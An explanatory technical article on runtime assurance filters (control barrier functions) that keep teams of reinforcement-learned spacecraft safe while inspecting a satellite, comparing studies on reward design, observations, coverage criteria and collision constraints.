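# Runtime assurance for teams of learned spacecraft inspecting a satellite

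## The inspection task, the learned controller and the safety filter

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping an automatic controller safe while it runs. A separate runtime assurance filter checks every command the controller issues and changes any that would break a safety rule. Some fighter aircraft already carry such a filter. Researchers are now building filters for small spacecraft, each steered by a neural network, that fly around another satellite and photograph it.

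The satellite under inspection, called the chief, does not manoeuvre. The spacecraft that fly around it are called deputies, or servicers in some papers. Operators want an inspection before they repair, refuel or deorbit a satellite, to find docking points and damage. *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics* (Stephenson and Schaub, 2025) notes that such flights still take a lot of ground support, with staff uploading prepared command sequences and monitoring the result. In 2005 the DART mission, a test of autonomous rendezvous, suffered a series of faults and hit its target. Two years later the Orbital Express experiment completed an autonomous fly-around inspection (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, 2025).

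An inspection may use several deputies because a lone one may take a long time to reach the last patches of surface, which its camera can record only when they are both in view and in sunlight. In simulations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024), a single deputy finished the task in about 90% of runs at best, while teams of three to five always finished, and larger teams mostly took less time. When Stephenson and Schaub put two copies of a policy trained for solo work around the same chief, the pair finished sooner but burned fuel at twice the rate. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning satellite guidance for triangulation of a moving object* (2023) makes a military case for cooperating satellites, which may raise the odds of success in contested space, and for autonomy, which shortens reaction times and reduces operators'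 workload.

### Where the work comes from

Much of this research belongs to Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS), a three-year programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A 2024 AFRL fact sheet of the same name calls AI "brittle" and presents runtime assurance as the remedy. The programme pairs neural networks for multi-satellite control with filters and an interface for human supervisors. An operator picks a trained network, sets the limits inside the filter, and can override both with scripted commands. The programme evaluated this hypothetical mission in simulation and built a laboratory where aerial drones stand in for satellites.

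Most of the argument about teams comes from two STARS studies. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, developed the filters and tested them on a conventional controller they had designed to violate the constraints. The December 2024 study then applied a filter to teams with learned controllers. The Autonomous Vehicle Systems Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder developed a different method, for spacecraft that fire short burns and coast in between. The lab started with a single inspector in Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub's *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees* and extended the method to several in 2025.

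### How a deputy moves

Both groups describe the motion in Hill's frame, a set of axes that travels with the chief. The chief sits at the origin. The x axis points away from the Earth, y points along the chief's direction of travel, and z is perpendicular to the orbital plane. If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy stays close, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations give the deputy's acceleration:

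$$\ddot x = 3n^2x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = -n^2 z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

Here n is the mean motion (the angle the chief travels around the Earth each second), m is the deputy's mass, and the F terms are thrust. The term 3n²x pushes a deputy above or below the chief further away from it. The two terms with 2n come from the rotation of the frame and bend any movement in the orbital plane sideways. The term −n²z pulls the deputy back towards the plane, so it swings back and forth through the plane once per orbit.

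In the 2023 study, n is 0.001027 radians per second, which gives an orbital period of about 102 minutes. The deputy is a 12 kg CubeSat with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis, enough to accelerate it at 0.083 m/s². At the study's maximum distance and speed, 1 km and 1 m/s, the two natural terms in the x equation add up to about 0.005 m/s², a sixteenth of the acceleration available from thrust. A filter therefore has ample thrust to counteract the natural accelerations, at least for a while.

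Over longer periods the orbit matters a great deal. Suppose a deputy sits motionless 100 m above the chief and its thrusters fail. One orbit later it is again 100 m above, but 3.8 km behind. A deputy can sit still without thrust only at points directly ahead of or behind the chief on the same orbit, so Pilone and Bucchioni (2026) are nearly right when they write, in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, that an inspector "has no rest state". Drifting is also useful, since it carries the camera to new viewpoints without using fuel. When the same paper's planner could let the deputy drift, delta-v (the total velocity change from the thrusters, the usual measure of fuel use) fell from 6.8 to 3.4 m/s.

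### The learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, here in simulation. At each step a neural network, the policy, receives observations such as the deputy's position and the direction of the Sun, and outputs a command. The simulator then advances one step and returns a number, the reward. A complete run is called an episode. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Both research groups use proximal policy optimization, a 2017 algorithm. It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each command turned out than the policy's average from that situation, and adjusts the network to make the better ones more likely. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, because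 a big step based on noisy estimates can ruin a working policy.

Subtracting reward for collisions helps, but training maximizes average reward, so a controller can still score well if it rarely collides. In the 2024 study, the reward falls by 1 if a deputy completes the inspection on a collision course with the chief, and by 0.1 for each metre per second of delta-v. Leaving discounting aside, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that collision course lowers the expected reward as much as using 0.01 m/s of delta-v. A larger penalty gives collisions more weight but does not rule them out. Training also visits only a sample of the possible states, and nothing bounds the network's output in the rest.

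The measured failure rates are low, though far too high for a spacecraft:

- Stephenson and Schaub penalized collisions during training and still report collisions in 1% of 1,000 test runs without a filter. (A later passage of their paper speaks of three collisions, which would be 0.3%.)
- Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, trained a network to turn a spacecraft without pointing its instrument into a forbidden cone. With the reward penalty alone, 2.66% of 10,000 simulated manoeuvres entered the cone. With a filter added to the same network, none did.

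The pointing experiment is the cleaner evidence on penalties, because it holds the policy fixed and changes only the filter.

### What the filter computes

The filter takes in the current state x, meaning positions and velocities, and the command the policy requests, u_des. It puts out the command that goes to the thrusters, u_act. It also needs a model of the motion in the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$$

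where f is the natural motion and g is the effect of thrust. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations fit this form.

The designer starts by writing each safety rule as a function φ(x) that is non-negative when the deputy obeys the rule. For collisions with the chief, φ is the distance between the two centres minus the sum of their collision radii. The states that satisfy every rule make up the allowable set. A deputy in this set may still be unable to avoid breaking a rule later. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

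So the designer looks for a smaller region, the safe set, that is control invariant, meaning that from every state inside it, some command within the thrust limits keeps the state inside from then on. Weaker thrusters mean longer stopping distances and a smaller safe set.

A barrier function h(x) describes the safe set by being non-negative inside it and zero on its edge. To keep the state from crossing, h must not decrease at the edge, which is a condition the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Checking only at the edge is impractical, since the edge has no thickness and a deputy could be just inside it at one check and outside at the next. The filter therefore applies a softer condition everywhere:

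$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The strengthening function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge.

The active set invariance filter then solves an optimization problem at each control step:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u_{des}-u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h_i(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

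with u inside the thrust limits. The state is a known number at that moment, so each constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a standard type for which fast solvers exist. If the requested command already satisfies every constraint, the answer is the requested command. Otherwise the answer is the nearest command that does.

With many constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Dunlap and colleagues therefore added slack variables in 2024, which let a constraint be violated in exchange for a penalty in the objective, with a weight of 10¹². They allowed no slack on the two collision constraints.

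### A deputy and a wall

A one-dimensional example is enough to show how all of this works. The tutorial uses a vehicle approaching a wall. The version below uses the 12 kg deputy with 1 N of thrust and ignores orbital effects. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second.

The rule "do not hit the wall" is d ≥ 0. It will not serve as a barrier function directly, because its rate of change is −v, and thrust does not appear in that expression. There would be nothing for the filter to adjust. Stopping distance solves the problem. At full braking, 1/12 m/s², the deputy needs 6v² metres to stop, so its greatest safe speed at distance d is √(d/6). The barrier function is the margin below that speed:

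$$h = \sqrt{d/6} - v$$

Take α(h) = 0.1h. Working out the rate of change of h and rearranging gives a ceiling on the thrust F towards the wall, in newtons:

$$F \le 1.2\,h - \frac{v}{\sqrt{d/6}}$$

Now let the policy request the full 1 N towards the wall, whatever the situation.

| Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Greatest safe speed (m/s) | h | Ceiling on F (N) | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
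| 54 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 1 N towards the wall, unchanged |
| 24 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 N towards the wall |
| 13.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.44 | 0.44 N of braking |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1 N of braking |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.71 | −0.29 | none achievable | collision at about 0.7 m/s despite full braking |

The last row is allowable but not safe. In the other rows a solution always exists, because inside the safe set v never exceeds √(d/6), which keeps the ceiling at or above −1 N, the thruster's limit.

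The choice of α determines how early and how strongly the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h, the requests at 24 m and 13.5 m would both pass unchanged, and the filter would correct later and harder. A more cautious filter can have drawbacks too. When Yang and Ben-Larbi chose a much more conservative setting for a parameter in their barrier function, violations stayed at zero, but the average manoeuvre took 37 seconds instead of 28, and more manoeuvres failed to settle than with no filter.

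For a real deputy, Dunlap and colleagues used the same square-root barrier in 2023, replacing distance to the wall with distance to the chief and reducing the thruster's acceleration to 0.078 m/s² to allow for the worst natural motion. A similar barrier keeps two deputies apart. Pilone and Bucchioni adopted the square-root form for their November 2026 filter, and entries into the keep-out zone, the region around the target that an inspector may not enter, fell from 33% to none in 2,000 episodes. The 33% seems to come from a planner that had lost track of where the spacecraft had drifted, so it is better evidence of how bad a controller the filter can correct than of how often learned policies err. For comparison, their learned thrust policy still failed in about 7% of episodes.

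The mathematics of the safety argument does not involve the policy, so the argument still holds if engineers retrain or replace the network. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) lists the conditions it does require: the deputy must start in the safe set, a command that satisfies the barrier constraint must exist, and the functions involved must be regular enough for the theory to apply.

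### Adjusting a command or switching controllers

The active set invariance filter adjusts commands, whereas the older Simplex architecture gives full control to a backup controller if it predicts that the requested command would leave the deputy unable to recover. The F-16's ground-collision system works this way. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell into a dive. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

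The two designs behave differently near the wall. If the deputy starts at rest 24 m away and the policy again requests 1 N forward, a switching filter does nothing until the deputy is 12 m from the wall and moving at 1.4 m/s, the last point from which full braking can stop it. The filter then brakes fully. The adjusting filter, with α(h) = 0.1h, starts to reduce the thrust at about 21 m. In simulations in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the adjusting filters also intervened more gradually than the switching filters and kept the system slightly further from the limit.

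A switching filter also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. An unlatched filter returns it as soon as the state is safe again, which can cause rapid switching between the two controllers at the edge of the safe set. A latched filter keeps the backup controller active until a release condition is met, such as the deputy reaching a particular orbit.

The two designs also require different preparation. A switching filter may need only a backup manoeuvre and a simulation of where it leads, but its guarantee is only as good as that backup and the monitor that triggers it. An adjusting filter like the one in the wall example needs no backup controller, but someone has to find a control-invariant set and write it as a formula, which gets hard as the system grows. This kind of filter suits inspection because it can enforce many constraints at once without logic for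 deciding which emergency comes first. Dunlap and colleagues used it in 2023 for every constraint except the fuel limit, which they enforced with a latched switching filter.

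## Covering a sunlit surface: what the team is rewarded for and what each member sees

A filter only corrects the commands a policy requests. Those requests depend on the policy's reward and observations, which both depend on when a piece of the chief's surface counts as inspected. The studies define this so differently that a 100% success rate in one and a 99% success rate in another do not measure the same thing.

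### When a piece of surface counts as inspected

In their 2024 study of learned teams, Dunlap and colleagues model the chief as a sphere with a radius of 10 m and 100 evenly spaced points on its surface. A deputy inspects a point by viewing it through a camera with a 20-degree field of view while at least some sunlight reaches it. Operators may care more about one side of a satellite than another, so each episode has a random priority direction, and points closer to it have more weight. The weights add up to 1, and the team finishes once the points it has inspected have a total weight of at least 0.95. Van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination*, had already used this lighting test for a single deputy. Their ten trained policies inspected an average of 98.82% of the points, excluding the best and worst quarters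 of the results.

Stephenson and Schaub also put 100 points on a sphere, this time with a radius of 1 m, but they set stricter conditions for a picture to count. The deputy has to be within 250 m and must not view the surface at too shallow an angle. The Sun has to be within 60 degrees of the point's normal, the direction the surface faces, and the chief has to be outside the Earth's shadow. The team has to cover less of the surface, however, and finishes with 90% of the points that get enough light at some time during the orbit. Some points never do, because the chief in their simulations always keeps the same side towards the Earth, and if it also flies along the boundary between day and night, one side always faces away from the Sun. In their earlier single-inspector paper, Stephenson and colleagues set the threshold at 95% of these points.

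The lighting limit alone can make a task impossible. In the 2024 simulations, the Sun circles the chief once per orbit, in the orbital plane. At a point 70 degrees of latitude from that plane, the Sun is never closer than 70 degrees to the surface normal, so the point would never meet the 60-degree limit. About 13% of a sphere's surface lies beyond 60 degrees of latitude. If all points had equal weight, a team bound by the limit could reach at most about 87%, short of a 95% target.

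Dunlap and colleagues also assume that nothing blocks the sunlight. With the Sun in the orbital plane, the Earth would shade the chief for about 35 minutes of each 102-minute orbit, so the completion times they report are probably too short.

Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*, do away with the points and score the pictures. Each of three deputies carries a policy that decides when to take one, and a picture is worth the product of four scores, for distance, separation, lighting and self-shadow. Two of them are

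$$S_{\text{distance}} = e^{-10^{-5}(d-100)^4}, \qquad S_{\text{separation}} = 1-e^{-6\theta}$$

where d is the distance to the chief in metres and θ is the angle, in radians, between this viewpoint and the nearest one from which the team has taken another picture. The distance score is 1 at 100 m, 0.90 at 110 m and only 0.20 at 120 m. A picture taken 10 degrees from its nearest neighbour gets a separation score of 0.65, and one taken 30 degrees away gets 0.96. The lighting score is zero in the Earth's shadow and otherwise favours the Sun's side. The self-shadow score drops to zero if the deputy sits exactly between the Sun and the chief, where it would cast its own shadow on the surface it is photographing.

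Since the scores multiply, one low score gives the whole picture a low value. A near-duplicate also lowers the value of the picture it duplicates, so taking it can reduce the reward. Quinn and colleagues tested the pictures in two programs that build 3D models. One produced a clean model of some sections but left out others that the deputies had photographed. The other produced a fuzzier, more complete model, though part of the satellite's body was missing. A high image score is closer to what an operator wants than a count of points, but neither guarantees a usable model.

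### What geometry misses

All of these criteria work out the lighting from angles, without using the picture itself. Valluri and Riviere (2026), in *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested in October how much this can miss. They flew one simulated inspector around a model of the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station, in a photorealistic simulator. The planner and controllers stayed the same throughout, and only the rule for ticking off 200 points of interest changed:

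- The geometric rule requires a clear line of sight at a suitable range and angle.
- The illumination rule also requires the point to face the Sun and its calculated brightness to fall within a set band. It follows a 2024 paper by van Wijk, Dunlap and others.
- The learned rule passes the picture to a neural network trained to recognise components such as solar panels and radiators, and measures how uncertain the network's internal encoding of the picture is. Dark or glaring patches produce high uncertainty and a low score.

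They then measured how bright each point actually was in the camera image when the rule first ticked it off.

| Rule | Mean brightness | Points ticked off at zero brightness | Points above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.04 | 83.5% | 6.0% |
| Geometric with illumination band | 0.02 | 87.3% | 3.0% |
| Learned from the image | 0.57 | none | 81.6% |

The illumination rule did no better than plain geometry. Valluri and Riviere attribute this to its brightness formula, which ignores eclipses and the shadows that one part of the station casts on another. They also scored each planner by the other's rule. The planner using the learned rule collected 193 points under the illumination rule, almost as many as the 197 collected by the planner built for that rule. The illumination planner collected only 100 points under the learned rule, compared with 190 for the planner built for it.

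Among the team studies, Stephenson and Schaub's coverage figures are probably sound for the sphere they simulate, because a sphere cannot cast a shadow on itself and they do model eclipses. A real satellite has panels, booms and antennas that can shade its other parts, so a figure like "95% inspected" could include many black pictures. The learned rule also has limits, since brightness is only a rough measure of whether a picture is useful. Quinn and colleagues note that pictures of the shadowed side are often good enough to work with. Valluri and Riviere also found 12 well-lit points where the geometric rule did better than the learned one, with a mean brightness of 0.66 against 0.50. They add that it is hard to tell whether high uncertainty comes from the picture or from gaps in the network's training.

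### The reward

At every step, each deputy in the 2024 study of Dunlap and colleagues receives

$$R = \Delta w - 0.1\,\Delta v - 0.1\,\tau + R_{\text{aim}} - R_{\text{crash}}$$

Here Δw is the weight of newly inspected points, Δv is the delta-v spent in metres per second, and τ is the torque from the reaction wheels that turn the deputy, in newton-metres. R_aim is a reward of up to 0.0005 per step for pointing the camera at the chief, falling to about 40% of that when the camera is 30 degrees off. R_crash is the penalty of 1 for being on a collision course. An average point weighs 0.01, so the reward for inspecting it offsets the penalty for a burn of up to 0.1 m/s.

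The aiming term is small at each step but adds up over an episode. A step lasts 10 seconds and an episode can last two orbits, or about 1,220 steps, so a deputy that kept its camera on the chief until time ran out would collect about 0.6. If the team finished after 3,500 seconds, the same deputy would collect less than 0.2. There is no bonus for finishing and no penalty for time, so, leaving discounting aside, the reward somewhat favors delaying the last few points. Most configurations learned to finish in 4,000 to 5,000 seconds, although the minimum possible is just under 3,000. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the gap to fuel saving, which is plausible, but the aiming term may also contribute.

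The Sun sets the minimum time because it lights only half the sphere at any moment and takes half an orbit, about 3,060 seconds, to light the rest. Adding deputies cannot shorten this time.

The reward also does not depend on the distance between deputies. A collision would end the episode for the deputy involved, but the filter runs during training and prevents collisions, so the policy gets hardly any practice at avoiding a neighbour on its own. The policy can still learn to spread the team out, because a deputy that follows another finds few new points and wastes fuel.

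Designers must also choose how to divide credit within a team. As Dunlap and colleagues describe it, a deputy earns reward for the points it inspects itself. Stephenson and Schaub add a bonus for every deputy when the team reaches its target. Quinn and colleagues base half of the image reward on the whole team's gain and half on the deputy's own, and report that the mixture was essential. A policy can earn a purely shared reward from pictures that other deputies take, while a purely individual reward gives it no reason to leave them the good viewpoints.

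Quinn and colleagues also report that the result is sensitive to the weights. With a low fuel penalty, their deputies crossed the same areas repeatedly. Raising the weight from 3 to 4 was enough to produce efficient paths. When the penalty for each metre per second was about half the value of a perfect picture, the policies stopped steering and only drifted between pictures. Early in training, almost every action reduced the reward, so many policies either left the region at once to end the episode or did nothing. The researchers fixed this by starting with a fuel penalty near zero and a flat reward for staying in the region, then slowly raising the penalty. A designer who raises one penalty to reduce collisions therefore can't assume that other behaviour will stay the same.

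### What each deputy observes

In the 2024 study, the policy receives 22 numbers about the deputy itself and the task. They cover its position, velocity and rotation, its battery energy and temperature, the priority direction, and the directions of the Sun and the nearest cluster of uninspected points. Dunlap and colleagues express all directions relative to the deputy's body, which made the task much easier to learn.

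Other deputies are harder to represent. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so one that takes in each neighbour's position and velocity works for only one team size. Stephenson and Schaub accept this limit, arguing that operators know the team's size well before launch. Their jointly trained policies receive six numbers for each of the other deputies. To make one network work for any team size, Dunlap and colleagues divide the space around the deputy into sectors and give the policy one number per sector, much as a laser range finder would.

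The researchers tried dividing the space around each deputy into 8 sectors, one for each combination of front or back, left or right, and up or down, and into 100 sectors, each about 23 degrees across. For each sector, the deputy observes either the distance to the nearest other deputy or the number of other deputies there. Combining the two divisions with the two measurements gives four types of fixed-size observation, none of which includes the neighbours' velocities.

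In the distance version, a neighbour about to collide gives the policy almost the same input as an empty sector. The simulator divides each distance by 800 m and enters zero for an empty sector. The study defines two deputies as touching when their centres are 10 m apart, which gives an input of 0.0125. A distant neighbour gives a much larger number. This encoding is reasonable for spreading a team around a chief but poor for avoiding a crash. The filter does not depend on it, because the study assumes that the filter has every deputy's exact position and velocity.

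### Three deputies in training, one to five in the test

Dunlap and colleagues trained six configurations: one for each of the four observations, a baseline with three deputies that receive nothing about one another, and a policy trained with a single deputy. They trained each for 10 million steps with 10 random seeds, producing 60 policies. All deputies in a team run copies of the same network and pool their experience in training. The researchers then tested the policies with one to five deputies, copying the network into each added deputy.

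Teams of three or more deputies succeeded 100% of the time in every configuration, including those that gave them no information about their neighbours. A lone deputy succeeded 90% of the time with the policy trained alone. The choice of observations affected the results for pairs and the amount of fuel used.

| Observation of other deputies | Reward with three deputies | Success with two deputies | Team's total delta-v as deputies join |
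|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance, 100 sectors | highest | 100% | stays low |
| Nearest distance, 8 sectors | second | below 100% | stays low from three deputies up |
| Count, 100 sectors | third | 100% | rises |
| Count, 8 sectors | lowest | 100% | rises |
| None, trained in threes | about level with the policy trained alone | below 100% | rises |
| None, trained alone | about level with the baseline | 100% | rises |

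Delta-v is summed over the whole team, so if it stays level as the team grows, each deputy uses less. Policies given the nearest distance in each of 100 sectors kept the total level at every team size and finished fastest with three deputies. In one example episode, three deputies finished in just under 3,500 seconds and used less than 2 m/s each. This option needed longer training, though, because the larger networks started out behind the smaller ones and overtook them only later. Counting deputies in 8 sectors did worse than giving the policy no sector information, presumably because a count over an eighth of all directions is little help in deciding where to go.

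The 100% figure is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, since one unlucky seed can distort an ordinary mean, but it is the wrong statistic for judging reliability. The interquartile mean could still be 100% if one or two of ten policies sometimes failed.

Whether a team is worth having depends heavily on the time allowed. Stephenson and Schaub allow ten orbits, and a single deputy succeeds in about 99% of runs, taking 2.18 orbits and using 2.63 m/s of delta-v on average. Many of those runs would fail under the two-orbit limit of the 2024 study. Two deputies running copies of the same policy, sharing only a map of what they had inspected, finished in 1.74 orbits and used 4.70 m/s in total. They tended to follow nearly the same path and took nearly the same pictures. Deputies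 whose policies were trained as a pair, with each able to see the other's position and velocity, moved apart and used only 3.61 m/s in total, but they took 2.37 orbits, longer than one deputy alone.

Stephenson and Schaub conclude that a second inspector is "not particularly beneficial" for a simple sphere, though they expect jointly trained teams to be necessary for a target as complicated as a space station. Dunlap and colleagues found a clear benefit for an equally simple sphere. The two results are compatible if the main benefit of a team is speed, because only one of the studies requires speed for success.

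### Does success mean safety?

The 2024 study's definition of success includes some safety conditions. A deputy fails the episode if it hits the chief or another deputy, strays too far, runs out of power, or finishes on a path that would hit the chief within an orbit if the thrusters stayed off. A success rate of 100% is therefore evidence that the policies and the filter together avoided these outcomes, subject to the caveat about the averages.

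We learn much less about the policies themselves from these results. Dunlap and colleagues report five measures: success, reward, delta-v, torque and episode length. They do not report any run of the trained policies without the filter, how often the filter intervened, or how large its corrections were. With the filter on, a policy that steered at its neighbours every few minutes could have the same success rate as one that never came near them. The reward does not depend on neighbours and the distance reading almost vanishes at close range, so there is little reason to assume the policies would keep their distance without the filter.

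The study also does not count violations of the constraints that the slack variables let the filter relax. One of these constraints keeps the camera from pointing at the Sun, which could blind it. A deputy could violate that constraint, still inspect its share of the points in the simulation, and be counted as a success.

These measurements would be easy to make in simulation. Stephenson and Schaub ran their policies with and without the shield. Their unshielded pairs collided often enough to show that finishing the task in training is not evidence that a spacecraft will behave safely near another.

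Quinn and colleagues use no filter. Their thrust network loses 5,000 units of reward for each step within 25 m of the chief or another deputy, while a perfect picture is worth 100. This penalty is much steeper than the one in the 2024 study, but they do not report how often the trained deputies came within 25 m. They name safety assurances for learned controllers as particularly important future work, and suggest that a conventional predictive controller could take over the thrust commands and collision avoidance. Their work is more than a year newer than that of Dunlap and colleagues and defines a useful picture better, but it protects less well against collisions.

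### Learned policies and planned routes

Learning was first used in multi-spacecraft inspection to choose destinations rather than to command thrust. In systems that Henry Lei and colleagues presented in 2022 and Joshua Aurand and colleagues in 2023, engineers fix a set of waypoints around the chief and a learned policy chooses which one to visit next. Valluri and Riviere describe the 2023 version as three deputies that each choose their own viewpoints around a tumbling satellite. Fixed waypoints make the problem small enough to learn quickly, but they exclude paths between them that might have been better. In *Assessing Autonomous Inspection Regimes* (2025), Aurand, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to suboptimal guidance. Stephenson and Schaub point out that neither early system came with a safety guarantee. Policies that command thrust directly, like those of Dunlap and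 colleagues, are not limited to waypoints, but they rely on the filter for safety.

Inspection may not need learning. The motion follows equations that engineers have used since 1960, the chief does not manoeuvre, and the Sun's position is known in advance. A planner usually suits problems like this. The 2024 study compares only learned policies, so it does not show whether learning is necessary.

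The Boulder team has addressed this for its own method. According to the November 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Stephenson and Schaub published a direct comparison this year between learned policies and a probabilistic roadmap. A roadmap planner samples many possible states, works out which transfers between them are feasible, and searches the resulting network for a good route. The survey reports that the roadmap's front, its set of best available trade-offs, "dominates the RL front in the tested cases". One front dominates another if, for every trade-off in the other, it offers one that is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The survey does not name the measures, but they are most likely fuel and inspection time, as in the 2025 paper.

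The survey also gives the counterargument that a learned policy responds to the deputy's actual state in flight and needs little computing power on board. If a burn is too weak, the policy continues from wherever the deputy has ended up. Stephenson and colleagues made the same case when they contrasted their policy with a "brittle, off-line plan". The heavy computation happens on the ground, where training a single policy in the 2025 study took two to four days on 32 processor cores.

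That reply holds against a plan that ground staff upload once and never revise, but it is weaker against a planner that runs again whenever something changes. Valluri and Riviere use no learned policy for steering, yet their system keeps choosing new orbits and correcting its thrust as it goes. A small spacecraft's computer would have to replan fast enough, but for motion this slow it often has minutes to do so. Adding a filter also shrinks the learned policy's computing advantage. In the 2024 simulations, the policy issues a command every 10 seconds, while the filter solves its optimization problem every second.

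Learning is easier to justify when replanning is hard, for instance if the chief tumbles unpredictably or if several deputies would have to agree on a new joint plan each time one fell behind. If each deputy's policy takes in its neighbours' positions and a shared list of uninspected points, the deputies can adapt without having to agree on a new plan. The team results of Dunlap and colleagues are some evidence that this works, at least for a sphere and up to five deputies.

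## Constraints on one deputy and constraints shared by two

The equations of motion for one deputy contain no term for any other deputy, so only the safety constraints link the deputies in a team. For the 2023 filter, Dunlap and colleagues wrote twelve constraint functions. Nine are individual constraints, which depend on the state of one deputy alone. The other three are pairwise constraints, which depend on the states of two deputies, so a deputy that holds still can violate one because its neighbour moved. The table compares these twelve functions with the list that Dunlap and colleagues used in December 2024 for teams with learned controllers. The velocity limit counts as three functions, one for each axis.

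| Constraint | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | | |
| Distance between the centres of deputy and chief | at least 10 m | at least 15 m |
| Speed, falling with distance to the chief | at most 0.2 m/s plus 0.0021 m/s per metre | at most 0.2 m/s plus 0.0077 m/s per metre |
| Angle between the camera's axis and the Sun | at least 30° | at least 20° |
| Range from the chief | at most 1,000 m | at most 800 m |
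| Passive safety against the chief | 500 s of drift | 500 s of drift |
| Velocity along each axis | at most 1 m/s | at most 5 m/s |
| Total delta-v | at most 20 m/s, through a separate switching filter | no limit |
| Temperature of one component | not modelled | at most 10 °C |
| Battery energy | not modelled | at least 1 kJ |
| Rotation rate about each axis | not modelled | at most 2° per second |
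| **Pairwise** | | |
| Distance between the centres of two deputies | at least 10 m | at least 10 m |
| Angle between the Sun and the line joining two deputies | at least 30° | dropped |
| Passive safety against another deputy | 500 s of drift | dropped |

### The individual constraints

The speed and velocity limits are the easiest to enforce. Thrust changes velocity directly, so the designer only has to check that the thrusters can overcome the natural acceleration everywhere in the permitted region. For the 2023 speed limit, the worst case requires about 0.008 m/s² of the 0.083 m/s² available. That limit rises with distance from the chief at a slope of 2n, where n is the mean motion. The highest ratio of speed to distance on the closed ellipse that a deputy can fly around the chief in the orbital plane without thrust is also 2n, so the ellipse always stays within the limit.

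The range limit works like the wall in the earlier example, placed 1,000 m out. In the 2023 study, the Sun rule restricts a deputy's position, because the study doesn't model how a deputy turns and assumes its camera always faces the chief. The camera therefore points toward the Sun when the deputy is on the dark side of the chief, so the rule forbids a cone with its tip at the chief, opening away from the Sun. Passive safety means a deputy will not collide if it stops thrusting. The filter checks this by calculating where the deputy would drift over the next 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit.

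Close to the chief, the speed limit is the main protection against a collision. At 20 m between centres, it allows 0.24 m/s, whereas the collision barrier, which is based only on stopping distance, would allow 1.25 m/s. The barrier is stricter only in the last 0.3 m before the 10 m limit.

Two deputies that meet far from the chief have no such protection. At 500 m from the chief, each may fly at 1 m/s along an axis, so they can approach each other at 2 m/s without either breaking an individual rule.

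### Why a distance limit is not enough

Call the two deputies i and j. Let D be the distance between their centres, **e** the unit vector pointing from j to i, and Δ**v** the velocity of i minus that of j. The closing speed c is how fast D is shrinking:

$$c = -\mathbf e\cdot\Delta\mathbf v$$

Each deputy has a collision radius r_d of 5 m, so the plain safety rule is D − 2r_d ≥ 0. It fails as a barrier function for the same reasons the distance to the wall does. Two deputies with centres 11 m apart and closing at 1 m/s satisfy the rule, but they need 3.2 m to stop and have only 1 m. Thrust also does not appear in the rate of change of D, which is −c.

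Thrust appears only after a second differentiation, so control engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree two. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, a study of a single deputy that also controls its own rotation, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to handle this. They rewrite the rules for avoiding the chief and staying within range in terms of stopping distance, as in the wall example. For pointing, temperature and battery charge, they use a high-order barrier function, which differentiates the original rule twice and applies a strengthening function at each stage.

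The high-order method is more general, but it does not build in the thrusters' limits. Suppose the first stage limits two deputies' closing speed to 0.1 m/s for each metre of gap between their collision spheres. With a gap of 20 m, they may close at 2 m/s, but at that speed they must slow at 0.2 m/s² to stay within the rule as the gap shrinks. Two deputies braking along one axis can manage only 0.17 m/s² between them, so the filter's optimization has no solution, even though the deputies have ample room to stop. A smaller constant avoids this but makes approaches slower.

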